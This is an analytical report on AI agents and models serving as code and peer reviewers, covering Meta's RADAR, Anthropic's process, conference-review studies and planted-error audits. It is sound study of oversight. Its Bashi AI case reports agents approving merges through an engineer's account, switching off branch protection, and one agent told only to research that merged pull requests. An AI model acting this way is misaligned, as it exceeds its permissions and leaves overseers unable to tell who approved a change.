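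In that experiment, a language model used as a judge did about as well as the exact checker because its errors mostly left the candidates in the right order. A checker that looked only at the final decision gave nearly every candidate the same score, so the generator learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring, before any training, how often a judge prefers the worse of two explanations whose true scores are known. This measurement helped predict which kind of failure would occur, but the amount of damage varied between repeated experiments.

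In mathematics, the proof language Lean can check formal proofs exactly. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to supervise the training of judges for proofs in ordinary language, which could reduce the need for expert grading. But Lean checks only the formal statement it receives, so someone still has to make sure that statement matches the original problem.

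## What happened when agents took over code review

Several software companies already let agents approve changes to programs that people use every day, which gives some evidence of what happens outside experiments when a judge replaces a human reviewer. In code review, a programmer proposes a change, and a colleague reads it and either approves it or asks for revisions. On GitHub, a website where many companies keep their code, the proposal is called a pull request. Merging a change means adding it to the shared code, and reverting it means undoing it later.

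Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to work because experienced engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Coding agents have removed that advantage. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year and the size of a typical change roughly doubled, which meant about three times as much code to review per developer. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

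*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a study of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. An earlier version found that firms wrote about 30% more code after adopting coding agents but did not finish significantly more tasks, according to *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (Pipeline Mag, 2026). Reviewers asked for nearly twice as many revisions per pull request, although the pull requests were no larger, which suggests that the drafts had got worse. If so, a critic that returns bad drafts to the generator before a person sees them could save more time than a judge that approves good ones. The data are observational, though, and stricter approval rules after outages could explain part of the effect.

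The human review that agents replace is often cursory. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests and finds that 62% of approvals came without comment. Another 509 approvals came faster than anyone could have read the code. On some changes, then, an agent may only have to improve on a cursory review. However, Reviewsaur sells a tool meant to fix this problem, and a reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without comment.

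### How Meta's RADAR approves a change

Meta's system is called RADAR, for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review ("diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change). It approves only changes that look safe and sends the rest to people.

Ordinary software first checks where a change came from and what it touches. RADAR does not handle open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, or code that needs extra reviews. The other conditions depend on the author:

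| Author of the change | Conditions | Usual risk limit | Does a language model read each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program following fixed rules | Engineers have approved the program | None | No |
| Agent following a stored prompt | Clean record over 60 days, daily cap on changes | Safest 50% for prompts with a strong record, otherwise safest 20% | Yes |
| Other AI tool | Engineers have vetted its set-up | Safest 20% | Yes |
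| Person | Suitable role, and a place on the team's emergency rota | Safest 5% | Yes |

Each stored prompt covers one kind of job, such as deleting unused code. A prompt has a clean record if its changes caused no production incidents (serious failures in the live service) and people rarely reverted or rejected them. Two prompts that produce identical changes can therefore get different treatment if one has a worse record.

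The risk limit uses a score from a language model that Meta trained on its own past changes. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues explain in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* that the model learned to write 1 after a risky change and 0 after any other. The score for a new change is the probability the model assigns to writing 1. A limit of 20% admits the fifth of changes with the lowest scores. Departments can set their own limits, and one department effectively skips the score for changes by AI tools.

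Next, a language model reads the code itself. It sorts each part of the change into categories, including safe ones such as adding tests, rewording comments or reorganising code without changing its behaviour. It also looks for dangers such as logic errors and security holes. It approves the change only if every part is in a safe category, it finds no dangers, and it rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Automated tests and other fixed checks must also give acceptable results.

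If an AI tool wrote the change, RADAR then merges it after a delay, during which a person can reject it. If a person wrote it, that person can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. A change that passes a stricter set of checks can skip the later review too. A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer.

By the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, merged 331,720 of them, and was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. Its median review took 35% less time than the median review by people. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to finish with a change, which can't be right as written, because a time can't fall by more than 100%. Perhaps changes that people reviewed took over 330% longer.

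### Safe changes or a good reviewer?

Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes. The RADAR-reviewed changes also caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of the others. With so many changes, these differences are far too large to be due to chance. But RADAR selects changes for review because they look safe, so these changes should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them.

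Sorting changes by risk can produce a large gap in incident rates without any reviewing. Adams and colleagues illustrate their risk score with an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% of changes then cause 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate is less than one thirteenth of the flagged group's. RADAR's selection is much narrower, since most of its limits admit only the safest 5% to 50% of changes, and the language model then rejects anything outside the safe categories.

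A hypothetical example shows how misleading the comparison could be. Suppose people review 100,000 changes, and the safer half cause 2 incidents while the riskier half cause 100. An agent then takes over the safer half, and those changes cause 4 incidents instead of 2. The agent's incident rate is still one twenty-fifth of the rate for the changes people review. Judged by those two rates, the agent would seem the far better reviewer, even though it let through twice as many incidents as people did on the same kind of change.

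The rates also cover every change RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not merge, some of which may have gone to people and others never merged. Counting only the changes RADAR merged could raise the ratios to as much as a half for reverts and one thirty-first for incidents. The totals may also include changes that were made by fixed-rule programs and that no language model read.

A footnote in the paper comes closer to the right comparison, of RADAR with what a person would have done with the same changes. Domain experts examined all the incidents. The footnote is brief, but they seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is an opinion formed after the fact, in a paper by Meta's own staff, and it leaves out smaller faults that never became incidents.

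Meta also relaxed the risk limit, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's approval rate reached 60% of eligible changes and that safety stayed stable. This is stronger evidence than the raw comparison. If RADAR's results had been good only because it took the very safest changes, they should have worsened when it took somewhat riskier ones.

Adams and colleagues give the revert and incident rates only for all 535,000 changes together, not for the periods before and after the relaxation. The total could hide a rise among the newly admitted changes, but not an enormous one. If a fifth of the changes got in because of the wider limit, and those changes caused every incident, their incident rate would still have been one tenth of the rate for changes outside RADAR. So the wider limit probably did not let in a large amount of dangerous code. It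 is still unknown whether people would have caught more faults in the same changes, and Adams and colleagues say that other alterations to RADAR may have coincided with this one.

Meta could settle this with a randomised trial, sending half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers and comparing the outcomes. At 25,000 changes a day, it would soon have a large sample, although incidents among safe changes are rare. In an earlier randomised trial at Meta, Paraspatki and colleagues took more than 15,000 of the riskiest 5% of changes and gave some of them an extra human reviewer, along with a warning if the author tried to merge without that reviewer's approval. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk line rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. The risk score is only a prediction of incidents, but because the extra reviewers were assigned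 at random, differences between the changes themselves are unlikely to explain the result.

### The Claude Code team's process

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and Claude models write about 90% of its code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a process that combines most of the arrangements covered so far.

Before anyone opens a pull request, the agent that wrote the change runs the tests, and then a second agent reviews the change in a fresh session. Most changes have therefore been through at least one round of review and repair before a person looks at them. Once the pull request is open, several agents search for bugs in parallel. Verifier agents vote on whether each reported bug is real, and the system ranks the confirmed bugs by severity. A separate review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

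Running more searchers in parallel finds more real bugs but also raises more false alarms, which the vote is meant to remove. The vote can't recover a bug that no searcher reported, and extra votes add little if the verifiers tend to make the same mistakes, as Kohli's judges did.

A classifier then estimates the risk of the change and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without a rise in reverts or incidents.

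From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the revert rate had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more pull requests in total. These figures cover all the team's changes, so they avoid the problem of comparing a safe group with a risky one. But other things besides review could have changed between June and September.

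Wang reports that the team also "invested heavily in making it fast and easy to undo mistakes". Its process now has several safeguards that have nothing to do with an agent's judgment:

- A merge queue tests each change again on the latest version of the code.
- Flags let the team switch off a new feature without removing its code.
- Anthropic's employees use new features before the public does.
- New versions reach users gradually, so the team can stop a bad one early.

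Any of these that arrived or spread between June and September could explain part of the fall in reverts. The merge queue would reduce reverts by catching faults. The flags could reduce them even if the share of faulty changes stayed the same, because a team that switches off a broken feature or quickly writes a repair doesn't need to revert the change. The agents that write the code may also have improved, or the average change may have become smaller and easier to get right.

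Anthropic is also reporting on its own product. It sells a version of this reviewer, and in November it launched another set of reviewing agents called Claude Ship, according to *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduced the first product, reported that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. That share measures how often a person or an agent found something worth raising, but it is little evidence of how many bugs got through.

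*The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) cites an Anthropic report from earlier that year. The company looked back at bugs that had reached its live products and found that automated review would have caught about a third of them. All of these bugs had got past the existing checks, so catching a third would be a real improvement. To decide whether the agents could replace human reviewers, we would also need to know how many bugs the agents would have missed that the human reviewers caught.

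### Reviewers that ask for too much

Code review by agents also has problems that revert rates don't measure. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. A reviewer that can comment on the whole program will nearly always find something else to improve.

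Acting on review comments can also do damage. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents replaced each stage of a typical human review process. The average score did not change significantly. The reviewing agents found legitimate problems, but when a weaker agent made the repairs, it sometimes changed more than the review had asked for. In one case, Claude Opus's fix for a bug in how a web browser read colours passed every test until the review process broke it. Giving the repairing agent softer instructions reduced this damage. The effect resembles what Kumar and colleagues saw when small models revised their answers on a critic's advice, except that here the critic's complaints were valid.

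### How far other teams have gone

PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning toolkit, has adopted a version of RADAR called GreenLight. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer can now approve pull requests from the project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code.

The restriction to maintainers was part of the plan from the start. Yang (2026) explains in *PyTorch's playbook for AI coding, as of May 2026* that RADAR depends on trusting the person who submits the code, so automatic approval would be limited to maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files. The aim was to speed up changes that were easy to review without changing the standard for merging. Under that plan, the agent would replace a second opinion on a trusted person's work. At the time, PyTorch did not accept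 AI-written code into its main codebase unless a person had reviewed it, and the playbook made the human author responsible for every line.

Giving an agent more say in code review also means teaching it which problems are worth objecting to. In October, Yang (2026), in *AI Agents*, described Claude as "overly aggressive" when reviewing code and wrote it rules for deciding when a problem should block a change. One rule was to fix pre-existing problems separately.

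Some companies have gone further than PyTorch. At the web-hosting company Vercel, an agent reviews and merges 58% of the pull requests in one of its largest repositories without a human reviewer. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that this cut the average time to merge from 29 hours to 10.9. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents are involved in more than 93% of pull requests in the customer-service software company's two main repositories, and that more than 19% are approved automatically with no human reviewer. Like Meta and Anthropic, both companies describe systems they built themselves.

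Smaller teams can now do the same by changing a setting. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators could let its Copilot agent approve pull requests, though the option is off by default. A company that still wants a person to approve each change has to configure this carefully. Anthropic's training material *AI in the PR review loop* warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the number a pull request needs. A rule that requires one approval may therefore no longer guarantee that a person approved the change.

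The accounts from Meta, Anthropic and Vercel come from companies with unusually good automated testing or a strong interest in AI. The LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026 covers a broader group, with a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the report. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. This could mean anything from self-review in the same conversation to a fresh session with its own instructions.

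People usually still review code after agents are introduced. In the same survey, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Most of these agents therefore add to human review, and the human reviewers are struggling to keep up. In the survey, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-written code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents. That finding serves CodeRabbit's interests, but it agrees with what Meta reports about its own backlog.

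Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that the company ships most of its low-risk changes without human review. It counts the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who merge risky changes without asking for a review must go through a human reviewer until their record improves. Only 22% of respondents in the survey said their organisations track the defects that reach users, so most of those organisations could not run such a scheme or tell whether an agent was letting through more defects than their human reviewers had.

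## How AI reviewers compare with human reviewers of research papers

At Meta, people and agents reviewed different code changes, so it was hard to tell which reviewed better. Research papers allow a more direct comparison, because a person and a model can read the same manuscript. In peer review, researchers who had no part in a study read the manuscript, point out its weaknesses and often score it. Their reports help the authors improve the paper and an editor or conference committee decide whether to publish it. An AI reviewer acts as a critic when it helps improve a paper and as a judge when it helps decide on publication, and it may do one much better than the other.

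Peer reviews can rarely be checked against a correct answer, because experts can reasonably disagree about whether a result is important. Researchers therefore evaluate AI reviewers by asking people or models which review they prefer, comparing the AI's scores with human ones, or planting errors in a paper and counting how many the AI finds.

The growth in submissions gives conference organisers a practical reason to compare AI reviewers with human ones. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). Its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people.

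### Claude against paid experts

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make the strongest case for replacing human reviewers. Their human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service that gives academics comments on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, where King and Worthington both work, developed the service. Experts in the field choose reviewers from other institutions. The service pays these reviewers well, tells them that good work will probably bring another paid review, and asks them to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive comments.

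These conditions are much better than a journal's usual ones, and the reviews seem to have been good. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. Former journal editors told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

The study covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper with the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. It also reviewed each paper with a custom prompt and web access, running about 12 searches per review.

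GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews of each paper. It first decided from the paper alone which topics a review should cover, so that reviews of a paper without figures, for example, would get no marks for comments on figures. Three former journal editors judged a sample of the review pairs without knowing that one review in each came from a model.

GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one in all 132 comparisons that it decided, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the editors, who made 30 judgments, preferred the AI review in 26 of them. For every three incorrect claims about a paper in the human reviews, there was only about one in the AI reviews, which also cited no invented sources. Thirty judgments is a small sample, but allowing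 for chance, the editors' underlying rate of preference for the AI review is probably between 70% and 95%.

King and Worthington tested whether length or writing style explained the AI's lead. They compared only reviews of similar length, and they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The AI reviews still did better in both tests.

### What a preference for a review can show

Rewriting the human reviews tests whether GPT-5.5 favours the way models write, but not whether GPT-5.5 and Claude favour the same kinds of criticism. If both favour a long list of technical points, GPT-5.5 will rate Claude's list above a review that makes one deep objection. The two models come from different companies, but Kohli's panel showed that this does little to make judges' errors independent. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared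 human and AI reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and found that AI reviewers agreed with one another too much, both about single papers and across different ones.

The editors' preference avoids this problem, but the bioinformatician Heng Li objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026) that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a reviewer would. They could therefore see that a review was clear and thorough without knowing whether it had found the main scientific weakness. The count of incorrect claims depends less on taste, since a statement about a manuscript is usually right or wrong, but a review can be entirely accurate and still miss the paper's worst fault.

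Authors know their papers well enough to judge a review's depth, though they may favour one that asks for less work. Li found around 20 studies comparing AI and human reviews, only a handful of which had authors or reviewers as the judges. In one, authors rated the human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. The largest came from AAAI, which added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones, but their main complaints about the AI reviews were weak judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length.

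Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally do not find AI reviews better, but the AAAI survey, by far the larger of the two, doesn't clearly support this. Li's stronger point is that AAAI did not make authors answer the AI review point by point, as journals usually do. A list of thirty small criticisms is much less welcome when each one needs a written reply.

Other studies comparing AI and human reviews of the same manuscripts also disagree. King and Worthington mention a study of 119 articles at the journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

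King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers. Under the rapidPeer guidelines, reviewers are also not supposed to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal, so the experiment tested reviewers as critics and provides little evidence about who should decide what gets published. Turner also separates critiquing papers from deciding which to publish, and would leave that decision to an accountable editor.

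### Eight models and the conference record

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how AI models judge whether a paper should be accepted. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi. The researchers then compared the models' reviews with the conferences' records of the first independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, the reviewers' discussion, and the verdict of the area chair, a senior researcher who weighs the reviews and decides.

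Single models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and Kimi K3 came closest. The combined scores of eight models were only as good as those of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. The same effect limits the effective number of judges, though that measure counts fully independent judges rather than human reviewers.

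For scoring alone, a panel of models that falls slightly short of three human reviewers is close to what a conference already has. ICLR papers typically get three or four reviews (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026, *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*). An organiser who can't find enough competent reviewers might reasonably accept such a panel.

The written reviews are more worrying. Even combined, the eight models' reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, so replacing people with models would lose a large part of what human reviewers say. The figure doesn't measure how much of that loss would matter, since some of the missed weaknesses may have been unimportant or mistaken. It also doesn't count faults that only the models noticed. A second group of people would have missed many of the weaknesses too, because human reviewers miss each other's points.

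When the models read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but not closer to the human scores, much as in the debates that Choi and colleagues studied. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out missed weaknesses, and discouraging conformity. None both restored the reviewers' independence and improved the panel's scores.

Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports a separate test in which nine AI decision-makers took the area chair's place. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they worked from AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they worked from the original human reviews. All nine voted to accept one paper that the conference had rejected, but most voted to reject it when they worked from the human reviews.

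Part of this difference comes from the study's design. The real area chair had read the same human reviews, so a model that reads them has the main evidence behind the decision it must match. A decision-maker with AI reviews could also be right when it disagrees with the conference. The unanimity is still a problem for anyone who plans to send only disputed papers to a person, because none of these papers would have been sent.

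### Errors planted in real papers

Planting errors in papers provides the ground truth that these comparisons lack. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had a model insert 357 errors into copies of 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors were in mathematics, numbers, citations, or general consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place of a result in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. Each altered copy had no more than four errors, and every reviewer also read a clean copy.

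Twelve reviewing systems took part. Some models received a single sentence asking for a referee report, and others received long instructions on what to check. The table shows the share of planted errors that nine of the systems found:

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
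| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code, long instructions and tools | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Depending on the model and prompt, an "AI review" can find one error in ten or eight in ten. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found almost no errors. Its size probably explains much of this, but the result also shows that a model can learn to write in the form of a review without learning to check a paper. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers have mostly evaluated AI reviewers by how well they imitate human reviews, which would not expose this failure.

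Skepthical, the team's own system, runs several specialist agents in parallel to check equations with algebra software, check numbers with code, and read the cited papers. On astrophysics, it significantly outperformed GPT-5.5 with the long instructions. But with shorter instructions, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors and 76.1% of the machine-learning ones, almost as many as Skepthical. One model with a good prompt therefore provided most of the benefit of dividing the job between agents.

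The main exception was citation errors in astrophysics, where Skepthical found 46.7% and no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical was designed to download the cited papers every time, while Claude Code could have downloaded them but never did. This advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew more of the literature.

On the clean copies, fewer than 10% of most systems' complaints were clearly false. Skepthical's rates were 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. Single models with the long instructions did worse on the machine-learning papers, at 11.5–22.7%. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so an author who gets one should check the algebra before changing anything.

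Models also decided whether each review had found each planted error, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper. No human reviewers took the same test, so we can't say whether people would have found more or fewer errors. Li, who is otherwise sceptical of AI review, accepts that spotting errors is one of its strengths.

Finding an error also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will act on it. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed numbers in the text of papers so that they contradicted the rest. AI reviewers quoted the wrong numbers in their reports but barely lowered their scores. One wrong number had almost no effect on a paper's score, and changing five lowered it only slightly more than deleting them did. A person who reads such a report can ask for a correction, but a system that accepts papers based on their scores would let most of the errors through. AI reviewers' scores are also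 easy to raise. Baumann and colleagues found that rewriting a paper with a language model could increase them significantly.

### Criticism from the appendix

Ghosh and colleagues asked four recent GPT and Claude models for conference-style reviews and traced each criticism to the part of the paper it came from. For ICLR papers, 62.0% of the models' criticisms involved the appendix, compared with 8.4% of those in human reviews written before AI reviewing was common. The appendix holds supporting material such as settings, extra tables and additional experiments.

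The difference is smaller if we count only criticisms based solely on the appendix, at 14.2% for the models and 4.4% for people. Most of the models' other criticisms also drew on the main text, for example where an equation used one weight and the appendix reported another. Such checks are useful, and few people have the patience for them. The AI-reviewed papers also had longer appendices, at least 15 pages compared with at least 10 for the papers that people reviewed, so there was more to criticise.

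Still, the models focused on different things from human reviewers. They rarely criticised the opening pages, where authors explain the problem and why it matters, while human reviewers often did. Presentation problems, such as hiding an essential explanation in the appendix, made up 32.2% of human criticisms of appendices, compared with 2.1% of the models' criticisms. The models more often asked for further experiments, repeated runs and significance tests.

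Ghosh and colleagues did not assess whether the criticisms were correct or useful, so the study doesn't show that the AI reviews were worse. Its findings do fit the AAAI authors' complaints about nitpicking and weak judgement of the big picture. They also suggest that eight models could miss the same human criticism if all of them accept the paper's account of why the problem matters and go straight to the details. More capable models may not fix this, because GPT-5 drew less than 30% of its criticisms from appendix material, while its successors drew about 60–70%.

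### Better reviews and shared omissions

An AI review can be better than a human one on average even if a panel of AI reviewers is worse than a panel of people. In a hypothetical paper with ten faults, each human reviewer might have a 40% chance of finding each fault, independently of the other reviewers. If every AI reviewer finds the same six faults, adding more AI reviewers won't uncover the other four.

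| Reviewers | Faults found on average |
|---|---|
| One person | 4.0 |
| One model | 6.0 |
| Eight models | 6.0 |
| Three people | 7.8 |
| Two people and one model | 8.6 |

King and Worthington compared single reviews, and on that comparison the model's review is better than a person's. Replacing one person on a panel of three with a model also improves the result, but replacing all three makes it worse. The numbers exaggerate this contrast, because real models' reviews don't overlap completely and human reviewers share some blind spots.

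Even here, agreement with the human reviews would be a poor measure of quality. On average, the three people miss about two of the ten faults, and a model that found those would get no credit for it. A model trained to match the human reviews might even learn to leave such faults out.

The mixed panel's advantage depends on its human reviewers finding faults for themselves, and they may be doing this less. In Ghosh and colleagues' samples of reviews posted under human reviewers' names at ICLR, the share of criticisms involving the appendix rose from 6.1% in 2024 to 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that reviewers are copying points from newer models. Longer appendices in the latest sample may explain some of the rise. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) also found that reviews of the same paper have become more alike in what they criticise, even among reviews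 that a detector did not flag as AI-written. If two of a paper's three reviewers paste in a model's list of weaknesses, the conference gets fewer than three independent opinions.

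## What is lost when no person reviews, and how to check the judge

A judging agent can find more faults than a human reviewer would and still leave part of a supervisor's job undone. Someone has to notice when the request itself was a mistake, understand the finished work well enough to change it later, and answer for the decision to use it. A company that stops reading the work also loses its usual way of finding out how good the judge is, so it needs another way to check.

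### Noticing that the goal is wrong

A developer can tell a judge to look for things the request left out, such as the option to change a telephone number in the shop example. This helps only if the judge can work out what the person would have wanted.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by giving an agent one employee's job for a simulated workday, with other language models playing the colleagues. In one task, the agent is a programming director at a television station, and a network broadcast has displaced an advertiser's show. The agent must not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. A language model acts as the judge, applying 566 checks of this kind across 100 tasks.

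The team then removed the checks and gave five models the records of 446 workdays, asking only whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of the five objected to only 22–38% of the days that the judge with the checks had marked as failed. Among the failures that the models let pass, counting only checks that human reviewers had rated as fair, the model never mentioned the failure in 47% of cases, and in 39% it described what the agent had done and called it right. On two of the days at the television station, the agent offered the slot too early. The five models judged each of those days three times, and all 30 verdicts were favourable.

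People had set the standard, so a model that disagreed with it counted as wrong, and nobody asked human judges the same open question. A human supervisor might not have noticed more, since professionals who worked through some of the simulated days did no better than the average agent on discretion and fairness. But the judge could catch these failures only because people had accepted a written standard for each task beforehand.

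### Keeping people's understanding of the work

Programmers also learn about each other's code by reviewing it. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues for ending mandatory human review, but cites research at Microsoft that found the main value of review was shared knowledge and more maintainable code, rather than finding deep bugs. Monperrus suggests that agents could write an explanation whenever they merge a change. Monperrus concedes that teams might still lose the informal conversations through which programmers pick up unwritten knowledge, and would need pair programming and mentoring to make up for the loss.

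Macedo (2026) calls this loss "comprehension debt" in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*. The faster agents ship code, the more code a team has that none of its members understand. This becomes a problem when an agent can't fix a fault and a person has to. Neither Monperrus nor Macedo measured the loss, but it must be much greater for a payment system that a company may spend ten years changing than for a script that will run once.

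### Who approved the change

A company can require a second person to approve every change and still be unable to say who approved a particular one. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this happened at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. Bashi's software analyses borrowers' confidential financial documents, and the company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how it protects its clients' data. As evidence, it planned to show that every change to its main code had a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's.

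Manji was directing many Claude Code sessions at once, and they acted through Manji's GitHub account. Excluding routine bot updates, all 263 merges into the main code between 3 and 16 October 2026 met the rule. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was submitted by an agent session through Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the change also showed signs of an agent's involvement on the author's side, though on GitHub each looked like one person's work approved by another.

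Some of the 71 approvals relayed a decision that Manji had made, and Manji had left others to the agents, but nobody recorded which were which. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product. If one of them leaked a client's documents, GitHub would list Manji as the approver, and nobody could tell whether Manji had looked at the change.

The shared account also let agents switch off the protection rule itself. In the days before 3 October, they did so for individual merges and then switched it back on, mostly under an emergency procedure that the company had recorded. Written instructions were a weak restraint. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Of 45 standing corrections that Bashi had written down for its agents, 35 had no enforcement mechanism.

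Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from people, and letting only people change the protection settings. Any record of who made a decision should go through a channel that agents can't use, since otherwise an agent could write the record. Bashi had not yet made these changes when Manji wrote the paper.

Separate accounts would show who approved a change, but not how carefully that person had read it. One of Bashi's two other engineers also used agents to read changes and draft reviews, then checked their findings before approving. The same engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", but GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes went into the main code without the precondition being met. The study covers only Bashi, which has three engineers, and the person whose approvals were in question wrote it. Other companies may have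 the same problem without knowing it, because Manji could identify the 71 approvals only by matching GitHub's records to saved transcripts of the agents' sessions.

### How well people supervise agents

Monperrus argues that little is lost when people stop reviewing, because human review of agents' code gives only an appearance of safety. Agents write more code than people can read, so hurried reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. Monperrus proposes having an independent agent review the code and calling in a person only if the agent is unsure, the risk is high, or a named person must bear legal responsibility.

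Records from GitHub partly support this. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 AI-written pull requests in fairly popular public projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only 15.9%. But human-written code did not get much more attention. In projects with both kinds, 28.9% of AI-written and 34.5% of human-written pull requests had no review, and people took part in reviewing about 30% of each. On AI-written code, 26% of the human comments were commands to an agent, compared with 2% on human-written code. These figures leave out anyone who read a change without commenting. When people do review AI-written code, they may put more effort into it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis in which they went through 11.8% more rounds of review than for human-written code.

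In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the available tests but broke one of the written requirements. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

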